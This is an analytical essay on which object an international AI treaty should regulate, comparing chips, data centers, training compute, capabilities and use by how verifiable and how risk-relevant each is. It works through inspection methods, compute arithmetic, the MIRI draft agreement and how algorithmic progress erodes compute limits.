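# Verifiability and risk relevance in choosing what an AI treaty regulates

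## What a treaty can count and how far it lies from harm

An international AI treaty is an agreement in which states limit how they develop or use artificial intelligence (AI) and accept some way of checking one another. Researchers and advocacy groups have proposed several, chiefly because they fear catastrophic misuse, such as biological or cyber attacks, and AI systems that escape human control. Drafters of a treaty have to choose a treaty object, which is the thing the treaty limits, counts or inspects. It can be the chips that AI runs on, the buildings that house them, the computation used to train a new model, or what the finished model can do. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) observe in *How to Catch a GPU* that the proposals rely largely on controlling hardware.

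The drafters of an AI treaty want to prevent harm, but they regulate something earlier in the chain of events that leads to it. They choose something they can measure, such as chips. A proxy is a measurable quantity that a treaty regulates in place of the danger itself.

### Training, inference and FLOP

Developers train a modern AI model by feeding it data and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used in training. The best-known legal threshold, in the European Union's AI Act, is 10²⁵ FLOP. In pretraining, the first of two stages, the model learns to predict text and other data from a vast stock of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Post-training then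 adds skills and shapes behavior, often through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward good outputs and penalize bad ones.

Inference means running the finished model, as happens whenever somebody asks a chatbot a question. It needs chips too, and has needed more of them since developers began building models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

### From a chip to a harm

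The path from chips to harm runs through data centers, training runs, trained models, capabilities and behavior in use. Each step leads to the next only if some further condition holds.

Before a chip in a warehouse can compute anything, somebody has to install it beside thousands of others, link them together and supply power and cooling. Sales records do not show where that happened. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them but identified the facilities for only 15 percent. Epoch looked for large sites using public sources, so an intelligence service should find more.

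*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls it a "large leap" from finding a data center to determining how its owner uses it. The same hardware can be used to train a new model, answer customers' questions or run scientific simulations. Training a leading model requires the operator to commit thousands of chips for months. A large training run may also take place without a large data center. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), which deliberately plans for bad cases, assumes that developers will be able to split one run across distant sites with little loss of efficiency.

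What a training run produces depends on data quality and training methods as well as the run's size. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, therefore expects AI to keep improving even under a cap below the training compute in common use. Better methods, or algorithmic progress, let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) give an early example in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. By one estimate, the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could offer the same performance for a tenth of the price.

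A developer can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a shortcut called distillation. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes the effect as decoupling what a model can do in use from the original training run. An inspector who totals the smaller model's training compute gets a low figure, because the model's skill came from somebody else's larger run. Distillation requires a stronger model to copy from, so it cannot push the frontier forward by itself.

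A model's capabilities can also change after the training run ends. Developers add post-training, give the model tools and memory through software known as scaffolding, and let it compute for longer on each problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from compute at the time of use. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews proposals to base rules on something closer to the deployed system's capabilities than to the compute behind it.

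A dangerous capability causes harm only when someone uses it or the system acts on it unprompted. The risk depends heavily on who has access to the model. The developer may keep it in-house, sell monitored access, or publish the weights for anyone to download, and published weights cannot be recalled. The same report describes an "evaluation gap", in which performance on pre-release tests does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

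The last step toward harm depends on the victims' defenses. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses a model to write targeted phishing emails to a company's staff. The initial harm occurs only if the emails get the criminal into sensitive files. Wider damage follows if, say, the company makes arms and the criminal sells the files to a foreign state that copies a weapon. Staff training can prevent the break-in, and false documents on the company's servers can make what the criminal steals less valuable. The same model behavior can therefore do more damage to one target than to another.

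Counting chips is better for ruling out danger than for establishing that it exists. Large-scale AI needs a great deal of hardware, so a state that demonstrably has few chips cannot train or run leading models at scale, whatever its intentions. Algorithmic progress makes even this use less reliable, because a given capability requires fewer chips over time.

### Verifiability and risk relevance

Two separate ratings, verifiability and risk relevance, help in comparing the links. Verifiability is how well one party can establish whether another is complying, even when the other is a state willing to cheat. Risk relevance is how closely a change in the treaty object follows a change in the danger the treaty is meant to reduce. A good rating on one is no evidence about the other. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with a limit on the number of operations used to train a model. Inspectors might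 establish firmly that a developer stayed under the limit, but someone would still have to work out whether the limit addresses the concern behind it.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, list ease of measurement and external verifiability as merits of training compute as a regulatory measure, separately from "risk-tracking", its correlation with a model's capabilities and risks. They call risk-tracking the most important feature and perhaps the most controversial. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, rest the feasibility of governing compute on four properties: others can detect it, a government can deny access to it, anyone can quantify it, and few firms supply it. All four concern control over compute rather than the danger a model poses.

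*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of the state's governor, adds a practical consideration, which is when a quantity becomes known. A developer can estimate training compute before the run starts, but test results exist only once there is a model, and effects on society appear only after release. That delay is a serious defect in a measure if the treaty is meant to prevent harm.

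A treaty also needs a quantity that outsiders can measure. The California group notes that outsiders may be able to reproduce a risk test but may have to monitor the developer's hardware to confirm training compute. Risk tests are therefore easier to verify when a company offers its model to the public or a regulator can demand it. Under a treaty, however, a rival state can withhold its model altogether, which makes its data centers easier to observe than its test scores.

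### How much access the check requires

A verifiability rating means little without a stated level of access. One state can watch another's data center construction by satellite without its cooperation. But it needs cooperation to learn what the chips inside are computing, a task for which Harack and colleagues judge unilateral methods to be of limited use. A state can often learn more by demanding more access, so intrusiveness is a third consideration alongside verifiability and risk relevance.

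States resist such demands because they believe that the openness needed to show compliance makes them less secure. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. In AI, the secrets at stake include model weights, training methods and users' data. How much a check exposes can depend on its details. Harack and colleagues note that someone who samples a chip's power use a thousand times a second can extract data from it. Aggregated readings do not carry the same risk, and inspectors can still use them to estimate how much compute was used.

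In 2025 they judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-center computations but could after five years of serious effort, much of it on equipment that can check a narrow fact without revealing other information. They expected that even then, states could verify rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a limited extent.

### The two errors of a proxy

A proxy can miss dangerous activity and catch harmless activity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Puri, who found that models well below regulatory compute thresholds can pose significant safety risks, and that simply lowering the thresholds to block attacks with such models would disrupt many innocent academic and business uses.

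Moving the line reduces one error but increases the other. To reduce both, a drafter needs to regulate something more closely tied to the danger. The California report rejects thresholds based on a developer's headcount because they would miss small companies with powerful models, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and cover large firms from other industries that are only trying AI out. Even a rule on capabilities would restrict some harmless activity, because many capabilities have both good and bad uses. Bernardi and colleagues point out that removing a model's knowledge of virology might hinder bioterrorists but would also hinder students and scientists who work against disease.

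A government that wants to continue a forbidden program will look for a version of it that the treaty's definition misses. Finke expects similar behavior when a limit can be lifted by meeting a condition: organizations with money at stake will put substantial effort into satisfying the condition, whatever its intent. A proxy that tracked danger well before the treaty may therefore track it badly afterwards.

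### Rating the links

The ratings in the table are judgments that assume a rival state may cheat. The last column lists the access a serious check would require.

| Treaty object | Verifiability | Risk relevance | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | High for new chips, lower for old stock: few factories make them, but owners may already have hidden some. | Low: the same chip can serve a weapons program or a customer help line. | Low to medium: inspectors need production and location records but no view of the computation. |
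| Data centers | High for large sites: satellites may fail to identify those below about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. | Low: size limits what an owner can train but leaves the use open. | Low to medium: satellites need no consent, though confirming the equipment takes a visit. |
| Training runs | Low now, possibly high later: the monitoring equipment needs years of development. | Medium: more compute has tended to bring more capability, at a rate that changes with methods. | High: the monitors sit close to secret code and data. |
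| Trained models | Low: a model is a file that a state can copy and hide. | Medium to high: people run the model itself, but later additions change what it can do. | High: the verifier needs the weights or supervised access to them. |
| Capabilities | Low: a tester needs the right model and an agreed test. | High: the capability is what makes serious misuse or loss of control possible. | Very high: the test may reveal a state's most valuable skills. |
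| Behavior in use | Very low: the records stay with operators, and private users may keep none. | Very high: only access to victims and their defenses still separates use from harm. | Very high: the records contain personal, commercial and military secrets. |
| Harm | Low as a test of compliance: damage comes late and its cause is often disputed. | Complete: this is the danger itself. | Variable: anyone can see a blackout, but tracing it may require another state's records. |

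*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) puts the three measures it compares in the same order. Training compute is a very imperfect proxy for risk, but developers can measure and forecast it early. Capabilities are a better proxy, and evaluators can assess them more easily than risk. Direct estimates of risk would be ideal in theory but are highly unreliable in practice. Other industries do regulate risk directly. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. There is no comparable experience with AI from which to calculate such a figure.

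The capability row has a problem of definition as well as access. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) identifies agreement on how to define, measure and verify dangerous capabilities as the unsolved challenge, whereas it describes compute as quantifiable. The paper also hypothesizes that compute tracks specific risks more closely in military AI than in AI generally, which would make compute more relevant. This hypothesis still needs evidence, and Baker and colleagues' point that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military applications is a reason to doubt it.

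Bommasani (2025) states the trade-off in general terms in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*. Regulators can measure training compute reliably, but it may be a poor proxy for risk. Statistics on how people use a model after release can capture risk well but may be difficult to collect. Bommasani is discussing ordinary regulation, where an authority can order a company to hand over its records, so the gap in measurability would be wider between rival states. Bommasani finds researchers divided over compute thresholds. Some defend them if regulators implement them well, some would avoid them, and others would use them only alongside measures closer to the risk.

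Verifiability and risk relevance tend to trade off, but some candidates do badly on both. Outsiders may be unable to observe the size of a training data set, for instance, and size does not measure quality. Bommasani suggests that a combination of measures may work better than any single one. Koessler and colleagues would use compute first to identify models that deserve scrutiny, and then use capabilities to determine whether a developer must add safety measures. This approach requires an authority that can obtain a model once it crosses the compute threshold. Under a treaty, a rival state would have to agree to hand the model over for testing.

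## Counting chips and inspecting data centers

Hardware is the easiest treaty object to check, largely because building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, takes so much of it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists who advise the United Nations, lists this need first among its reasons for verifying compute. The amount used in frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The board's other reasons are the four properties that Sastry and colleagues listed. The last is the small number of suppliers. The board notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, so a verification system needs the consent of only a few players. It adds that the power to withhold chips also makes them a source of conflict, since some countries already restrict their export.

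A chip, unlike a model file, can be in only one place at a time, so two governments can agree on a number of chips and send inspectors to count them. The fullest account of how they might do so is *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Scher and Thiergart wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors an international halt to building more powerful AI. They assume that the cheater is a state willing to spend billions of dollars to deceive inspectors.

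### Declaring and tracing the chips

Inspection starts with each state declaring which data centers hold AI chips and how many. The state enters the chips in a registry of owners and locations, which owners update whenever chips change hands. Scher and Thiergart judge that states could set up such a registry in less than a year.

The parties first have to agree on what an AI chip is. Scher and Thiergart borrow the criteria in US export controls, which are based on a chip's total performance, its performance density and whether the maker markets it for data centers. The US government has already had to revise those criteria once. The registry also needs a common unit, such as the H100-equivalent, which expresses the computing power of different AI chips as a number of Nvidia H100s. If the registry recorded only the number of chips, a state could replace old ones with much faster ones and report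 no change.

Inspectors cannot rely on a state's declaration alone, so they compare it with records that other parties keep. They can track new chips from the factory to a data center because fewer than 20 plants make the leading AI chips. Scher and Thiergart would also track the specialized machines that these plants depend on. They think this would probably make it possible to prevent secret chip production for years.

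The records become less reliable as chips move away from the factory. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a guide to enforcing US export controls, proposes choosing chips at random and tracing each one through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse logs. Nvidia sells some chips directly to users, but others pass through server builders, or through distributors and then a scattered network of small resellers. Sellers can forge papers or hide behind shell companies, and Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as low in effectiveness.

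Recent smuggling cases support that rating. According to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai* (2026), the Taiwanese manufacturer had shipped the server to Malaysia. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports criminal charges over 917 smuggled servers.

### Counting on site

Before a visit, the operator gives inspectors an inventory with serial numbers and a map of the racks. The inspectors then check a random sample of chips against the inventory. The sample can be small, and the number needed hardly changes with the size of the facility. If 5 percent of the declared chips are missing, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, because 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95. If only 1 percent are missing, the inspectors need to sample about 300 for the same chance. Sampling can show that chips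 are missing from a declared site, but it cannot find chips that the state never declared.

Inspectors also have to check that the chips are real. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replicas with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers after the real servers had gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to confirm that the equipment runs and to examine the labels for tampering. A stronger but slower test is to power on a chip and verify its identity using the cryptographic key its maker built in.

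The timing of visits matters too. The Chip Security Act, a US bill to verify the location of exported AI chips, would accept "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one method. Rehman (2026), writing as a lay reader in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, rightly objects that an operator who knows when the auditors will come can move the evidence first. Visits should therefore be random or at very short notice.

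Inspectors can also name a chip by serial number and give its owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver it to a nearby office, such as an embassy. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption, since data centers already replace broken chips. One US supercomputing center replaced about 0.45 percent of its chips a year. The method suits export controls, where the worry is that a chip has left the country. It is weaker under a treaty, because a large state could fetch the chip from a secret site on its own territory before the deadline.

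### Cameras and seals

A chip count describes a facility only on the day of the visit. To check that the count still holds a month later, inspectors install cameras and attach seals that show whether anyone has opened the equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, already keeps surveillance cameras in containers that reveal tampering.

For data centers, Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing every camera in view of another and having each one prove its identity with a key stored in its hardware. Because software can now fabricate live video, they would add laser scanners that detect movement across a boundary around the chips. Cheating would then require fooling several independent sensors at once. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that states need not wait for tamper-proof equipment. Equipment that reveals tampering is good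 enough for a treaty, it argues, because a broken seal shows the other side where to investigate.

Cameras and seals work only at sites inspectors know about. The IAEA's early inspections concentrated on individual facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began using a much wider range of information about each state.

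States could take all of these steps with existing equipment. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work says that states could begin inspections "almost immediately with current technology". The obstacle is political, because each state would have to let foreign inspectors into its data centers and leave the inspectors' cameras running.

### Locating chips by signal timing

Remote checks could replace some of those visits. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server measures the delay. Light in an optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal traveled at most about 2,000 kilometers round trip, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometers of the server. Repeating the check from several servers narrows down the area. A slow reply doesn't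 show that the chip is far away, since a congested or indirect connection also causes delay.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost less than $1 million to develop and that a network of servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The check works only after someone has installed the chip and connected it, so it cannot reveal a diversion during shipping or storage.

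Commercial versions are already in use. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that its Fleet Intelligence tool, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips, covers more than 100,000 data-center chips. That is about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count. Nvidia will require the tool for neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, the tool combines server data with communication delays.

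The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Protections that work against smugglers may fail against a state that has the chips in its own laboratories. Scher and Thiergart worry most that someone could extract a chip's secret key and use it to make a different device answer in the chip's place. They think existing chips are probably insecure against the most capable states, and in 2024 they expected better ones to take at least two years to develop. A faster option is to seal the AI chip and a small secure processor inside an enclosure that disables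 the chip if anyone tampers with it. They estimated that this device would take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and fit to existing chips.

Avellar and Grunewald rate timing checks as highly effective, while Scher and Thiergart would rely on physical inspection for now, because the two pairs have different opponents in mind. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates for hardware-based verification between states in general range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

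### Why track chips and not buildings

A treaty could instead have states search for secret data centers. Scher and Thiergart think these searches should support chip tracking, but that a treaty should not depend on them. A secret site can be too small to find. A data center with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and satellites may miss sites that draw less than about 10 megawatts. The same amount of computing also takes less power over time, since the number of operations chips perform per watt grows about 1.6 times each year.

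Small sites matter if a developer can link them. Scher and Thiergart consider a training run that needs 100,000 chips, split among 20 data centers. Even if the split made the run 30 percent more expensive, a government determined to cheat could easily afford it.

Searching for data centers also turns up many that have nothing to do with AI. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80 percent of data-center power went to uses other than AI. If a treaty made states declare every facility above 5 megawatts, some would have to reveal the sites that run their classified networks. Inspectors would look for AI chips inside the facilities anyway, so the treaty might as well track the chips from the start. Tracking chips would also be less work, because it means watching fewer than 20 factories instead of hundreds or thousands of data centers.

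The argument depends on how small a violation the treaty has to catch. Scher and Thiergart accept that searching may work if only sites with more than 50,000 AI chips matter. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise predicts that parties to an agreement would very likely know about large clusters, and that covert violators would use small ones.

States can carry out much of the search without permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists satellite and infrared images, estimates of power use, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. A state can hide its activity from any one of these sources, but hiding it from all of them at once is harder. These sources are also the only way to detect what a state has left out of a registry.

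Chip tracking relies on production staying concentrated among a few manufacturers. A state that develops its own chip industry can refuse to let inspectors into its factories. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that this concentration is ending. The paper expects the most ambitious monitoring hardware to need 18 months to four years of research and then four more years to spread widely, by which time the factories may be harder to control.

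### Old chips and military sites

Factory monitoring doesn't cover chips already sold. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that millions of these chips existed and that they knew of no central record. Epoch AI has since identified the owners of most of the chips it counted, but not of 4.5 million. Governments could trace more chips than Epoch because they can compel the few companies that sold them to disclose their sales records. But a registry that accounted for 99 percent of Epoch's total would still miss about 200,000 chips.

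The gap grows with every year of untracked sales, so Scher and Thiergart want governments to start tracking sales and resales before there is a treaty. They also suggest tax breaks or other support for universities and small companies that move their chips into large shared facilities. The owners would still own the chips and use them remotely, and inspectors would have fewer buildings to visit. Old chips wear out and fall behind newer ones, but this helps only slowly, and algorithmic progress counteracts it.

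At military sites, inspectors may know that chips are present and still be unable to count them. Scher and Thiergart advise governments against putting AI data centers in sensitive military facilities for this reason. Tracking chips from the factory partly solves the problem. If inspectors can account for nearly all of a country's chips elsewhere, only a few can be on its bases, and inspectors don't need to enter them. This doesn't work if a government openly moves a large share of its chips onto a base. The other side must then trust the declared number or negotiate limited access, and a treaty is easier to write before the chips are moved.

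### What the count leaves out

Inspectors could know where every chip is without knowing who is using it. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Chinese companies could use advanced American chips over the internet while US rules barred the chips' physical sale to China. A new US rule in November 2026 restricted this access. A treaty would face the same problem, since a developer in one country can rent computing power in another.

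Nor would the inspectors know how much computing the chips had done. The training compute that a group of chips can supply is

number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilization × time in seconds.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Real training runs achieve only a share of that maximum, called utilization, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40 percent utilization, a reasonable assumption, one H100 performs about 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day (86,400 seconds). A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in one published draft treaty, therefore takes about 29,000 chip-days. The table shows how long different numbers of chips need to reach this limit and the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

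| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 9 to 10 months |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days |

The largest cluster that the same draft leaves unmonitored has 16 chips. At that size, counting the chips is almost enough to rule out crossing the lower limit. Somebody would have to run them without a break for five years to reach it, and by then the model would probably be long out of date.

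At the other end of the table, the count provides almost no assurance. The owner of a facility with 100,000 H100s declared for serving customers could divert the chips to training, cross the 10²⁴ limit in an afternoon and go back to serving customers. When inspectors next came, every chip would still be in its rack with the seals intact. At 40 percent utilization, the run would use less than a thousandth of the facility's capacity for the year. Spreading such a short run over so many chips would lower utilization, but even at 10 percent it would take only 28 hours.

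By the same arithmetic, a thousand H100s, about 0.005 percent of the number of chips Epoch counted, could finish the run in a month. If a treaty sets its limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors therefore have to find nearly every sizable cluster for the registry and check what the chips in each one are computing.

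## Limiting training compute and keeping the limit meaningful

A treaty that limits training compute regulates how states use their chips, so it addresses the danger more directly than one that only counts chips. Governments already use training compute in ordinary regulation to identify models that deserve attention. Some treaty drafters would go further and forbid training above a certain amount of compute. They need a limit that stays meaningful for years while developers keep learning to train more capable models with less compute.

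### Why compute became the usual compromise

A developer can work out a model's training compute before the model exists. For language models of the standard design, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* gives the usual approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens,

where a token is a word or piece of a word in the training text. A model with 20 billion weights and 8 trillion tokens of text needs 6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × (8 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP. An inspector can check that total against the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran, without reading the developer's code.

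Training compute has also broadly tracked capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's training compute and its error in predicting text, a measure that a treaty could also limit directly. Useful skills improve less smoothly. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, early models in GPT-3's development scored close to zero on arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute. Still, when GPT-4 was a leading model, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that frontier language models had consistently been the ones with the most training compute.

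In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler add that compute is harder to game than a test score. A developer who cuts compute without finding better methods gets a weaker model, but might easily lower the model's score on a particular test. The expense of large runs also keeps most universities and small companies out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computing costs about $7 million for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and about $70 million for 10²⁶.

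The EU now requires the developer of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. In the United States, a 2023 order by President Biden required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it. California's governor vetoed a state bill that had its own compute threshold. Neither the EU rule nor the Biden order stopped anyone from training a larger model.

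### A filter or a ban

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker calls these thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models often beat much larger ones. Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent as many weights, and Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B. Hooker attributes such results to better data and training methods.

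These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look. They measure size by the number of weights, but training a small model can take a great deal of compute if the developer uses enough text. They also compare newer models with older ones, which shows that a fixed threshold goes out of date but not that compute made little difference among models of the same year.

Hooker makes other criticisms that matter more to someone drafting a treaty. No government had explained why it chose a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. The rules also said too little about how to count FLOP, so developers could manipulate the total.

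Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk, since it correlates imperfectly with prediction error, which correlates imperfectly with capabilities, which correlate imperfectly with risk. They reply to Hooker that a threshold should only select models for closer scrutiny, leaving the choice of safety measures to later tests. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to identify the online platforms that must assess their risks.

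Mistakes under such a rule do little harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) finds that the main downside of a requirement to register large models with the government is some unnecessary paperwork. For rules that restrict what developers may do with a model, it calls for careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that governments can adapt.

The reply therefore gives little support to a ban. Heim and Koessler themselves argue that a cruder proxy should trigger less costly and less definitive requirements, and that stricter requirements need a higher threshold. A ban on training is about as definitive as a requirement can be. Yet the leading draft treaty would ban training at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU starts requiring tests and reports.

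Supporters of a ban answer that a filter assumes regulators can safely wait until the model exists. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that they can't for the most dangerous systems. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy of a model is gone. The weights of the top open models take up only about one terabyte, and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and in saved checkpoints. If testing after training comes too late, a treaty has to limit something inspectors can know beforehand.

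This turns the compute limit into a precaution. Its supporters accept that it will forbid many harmless models to stop a few dangerous ones. The case for it depends on how likely and severe they think the danger is. A reader who expects AI to cause serious but recoverable harm has good reason to prefer the filter.

A compute threshold used as a filter also needs to rise over time, while one used as a ban needs to fall. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10²⁶, so a regulator with limited staff would want to raise the threshold. Hooker proposes setting it at a percentile of the models released each year, which would also raise it as training runs grow. But a treaty meant to hold capability down has to lower its limit as methods improve.

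### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed proposal for a ban is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025, which includes a full treaty text. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues use "superintelligence" to mean AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and they believe that building it with anything like current methods could lead to human extinction. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building it until developers can make it safe, possibly for decades.

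The draft combines several numerical limits.

| Activity | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, including any that predates the treaty | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any training run below those bans | Above 10²² FLOP | Allowed only with advance approval and monitoring |
| Small training runs | Below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without oversight |
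| Keeping chips together in a cluster | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only at declared and monitored sites |

The approval process for medium-sized runs is intrusive. Before training starts, a state must report the code, the data and the expected number of FLOP to the coalition's technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing. They check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, and the technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it shows worrying abilities. In this middle range, compute is therefore used to select runs for closer review. The technical body could also permit larger runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

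Scher and colleagues address some of Hooker's objections to counting compute. Their definition of a training run covers pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer who uses low-precision arithmetic, which lets a chip do more operations per second, must report the actual number of operations or the equivalent at a standard precision, whichever is higher.

They chose compute because it is relatively easy to define and measure. They write that they "would prefer to limit training based on the capabilities of the trained system", but nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do. They also acknowledge that "nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous AI capability levels". Because they think a limit set too high could be catastrophic, they set theirs below the level at which they expected danger with the methods of 2025.

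The limit was also slightly below the compute used to train good models of that time. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its V3 model and 4 × 10²⁴ for R1. Scher and colleagues wanted this margin to guard against better methods. They set the reporting line at 10²² FLOP because models of that size had so far appeared harmless and hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

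The separate limit on further training exists because of the models developers have already released. In mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, many with public weights. A treaty can't stop people from running those models, so the limit is meant to stop people from greatly improving them.

### How the limit drifts

Barnett, who also works at MIRI, says a training threshold works only if advanced models require large clusters that inspectors monitor, and if the models developers can train below the threshold remain safe. Algorithmic progress undermines both conditions.

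Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁴ FLOP to reach when the treaty began would take 10²⁴ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²² FLOP three years later. Sixteen H100s at 40 percent utilization perform about 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP a day, so they could finish that training run in 67 days, compared with five years when the treaty began. Barnett gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold for the yearly decline. At 60-fold, the run would take 1.7 × 10²² FLOP after one year, or 30 days on the same 16 chips.

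The table shows how long a permitted but unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would need to match a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP on the treaty's first day.

| Yearly fall in required compute | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 20 months | 7 months | 67 days |
| 10-fold | 6 months | 18 days | 2 days |
| 60-fold | 30 days | 12 hours | 12 minutes |

The 12-minute figure is a reason to doubt that such a rate could last for three years, not a forecast. The early entries may be too high, however. Scher and colleagues assume lower-precision arithmetic and 50 percent utilization, which make the same chips about two and a half times as fast and would cut the 67 days to 27 and the 30 days to 12.

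Better chips don't change the result, because the draft sets its allowance in H100-equivalents. A cluster of faster chips must be smaller.

Matching a run below 10²⁴ FLOP on 16 chips isn't a disaster in itself, because such runs are supposed to be safe, but it means inspectors can no longer see work they used to supervise. Once the required compute has fallen a hundredfold, the run drops below the reporting threshold and needs no approval anywhere. That takes a little over four years if the required compute falls 3-fold a year, two years at 10-fold and about 13 months at 60-fold.

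How long the limit works also depends on how much compute it would take to train a catastrophic model, which is unknown. Suppose it would take 10²⁶ FLOP with the methods available when the treaty starts. The ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would then have a hundredfold margin, which progress would use up in the same four years, two years or 13 months. After that, a developer could build the dangerous model without exceeding the limit. If the true figure were 10²⁵ FLOP, the margin would last half as long.

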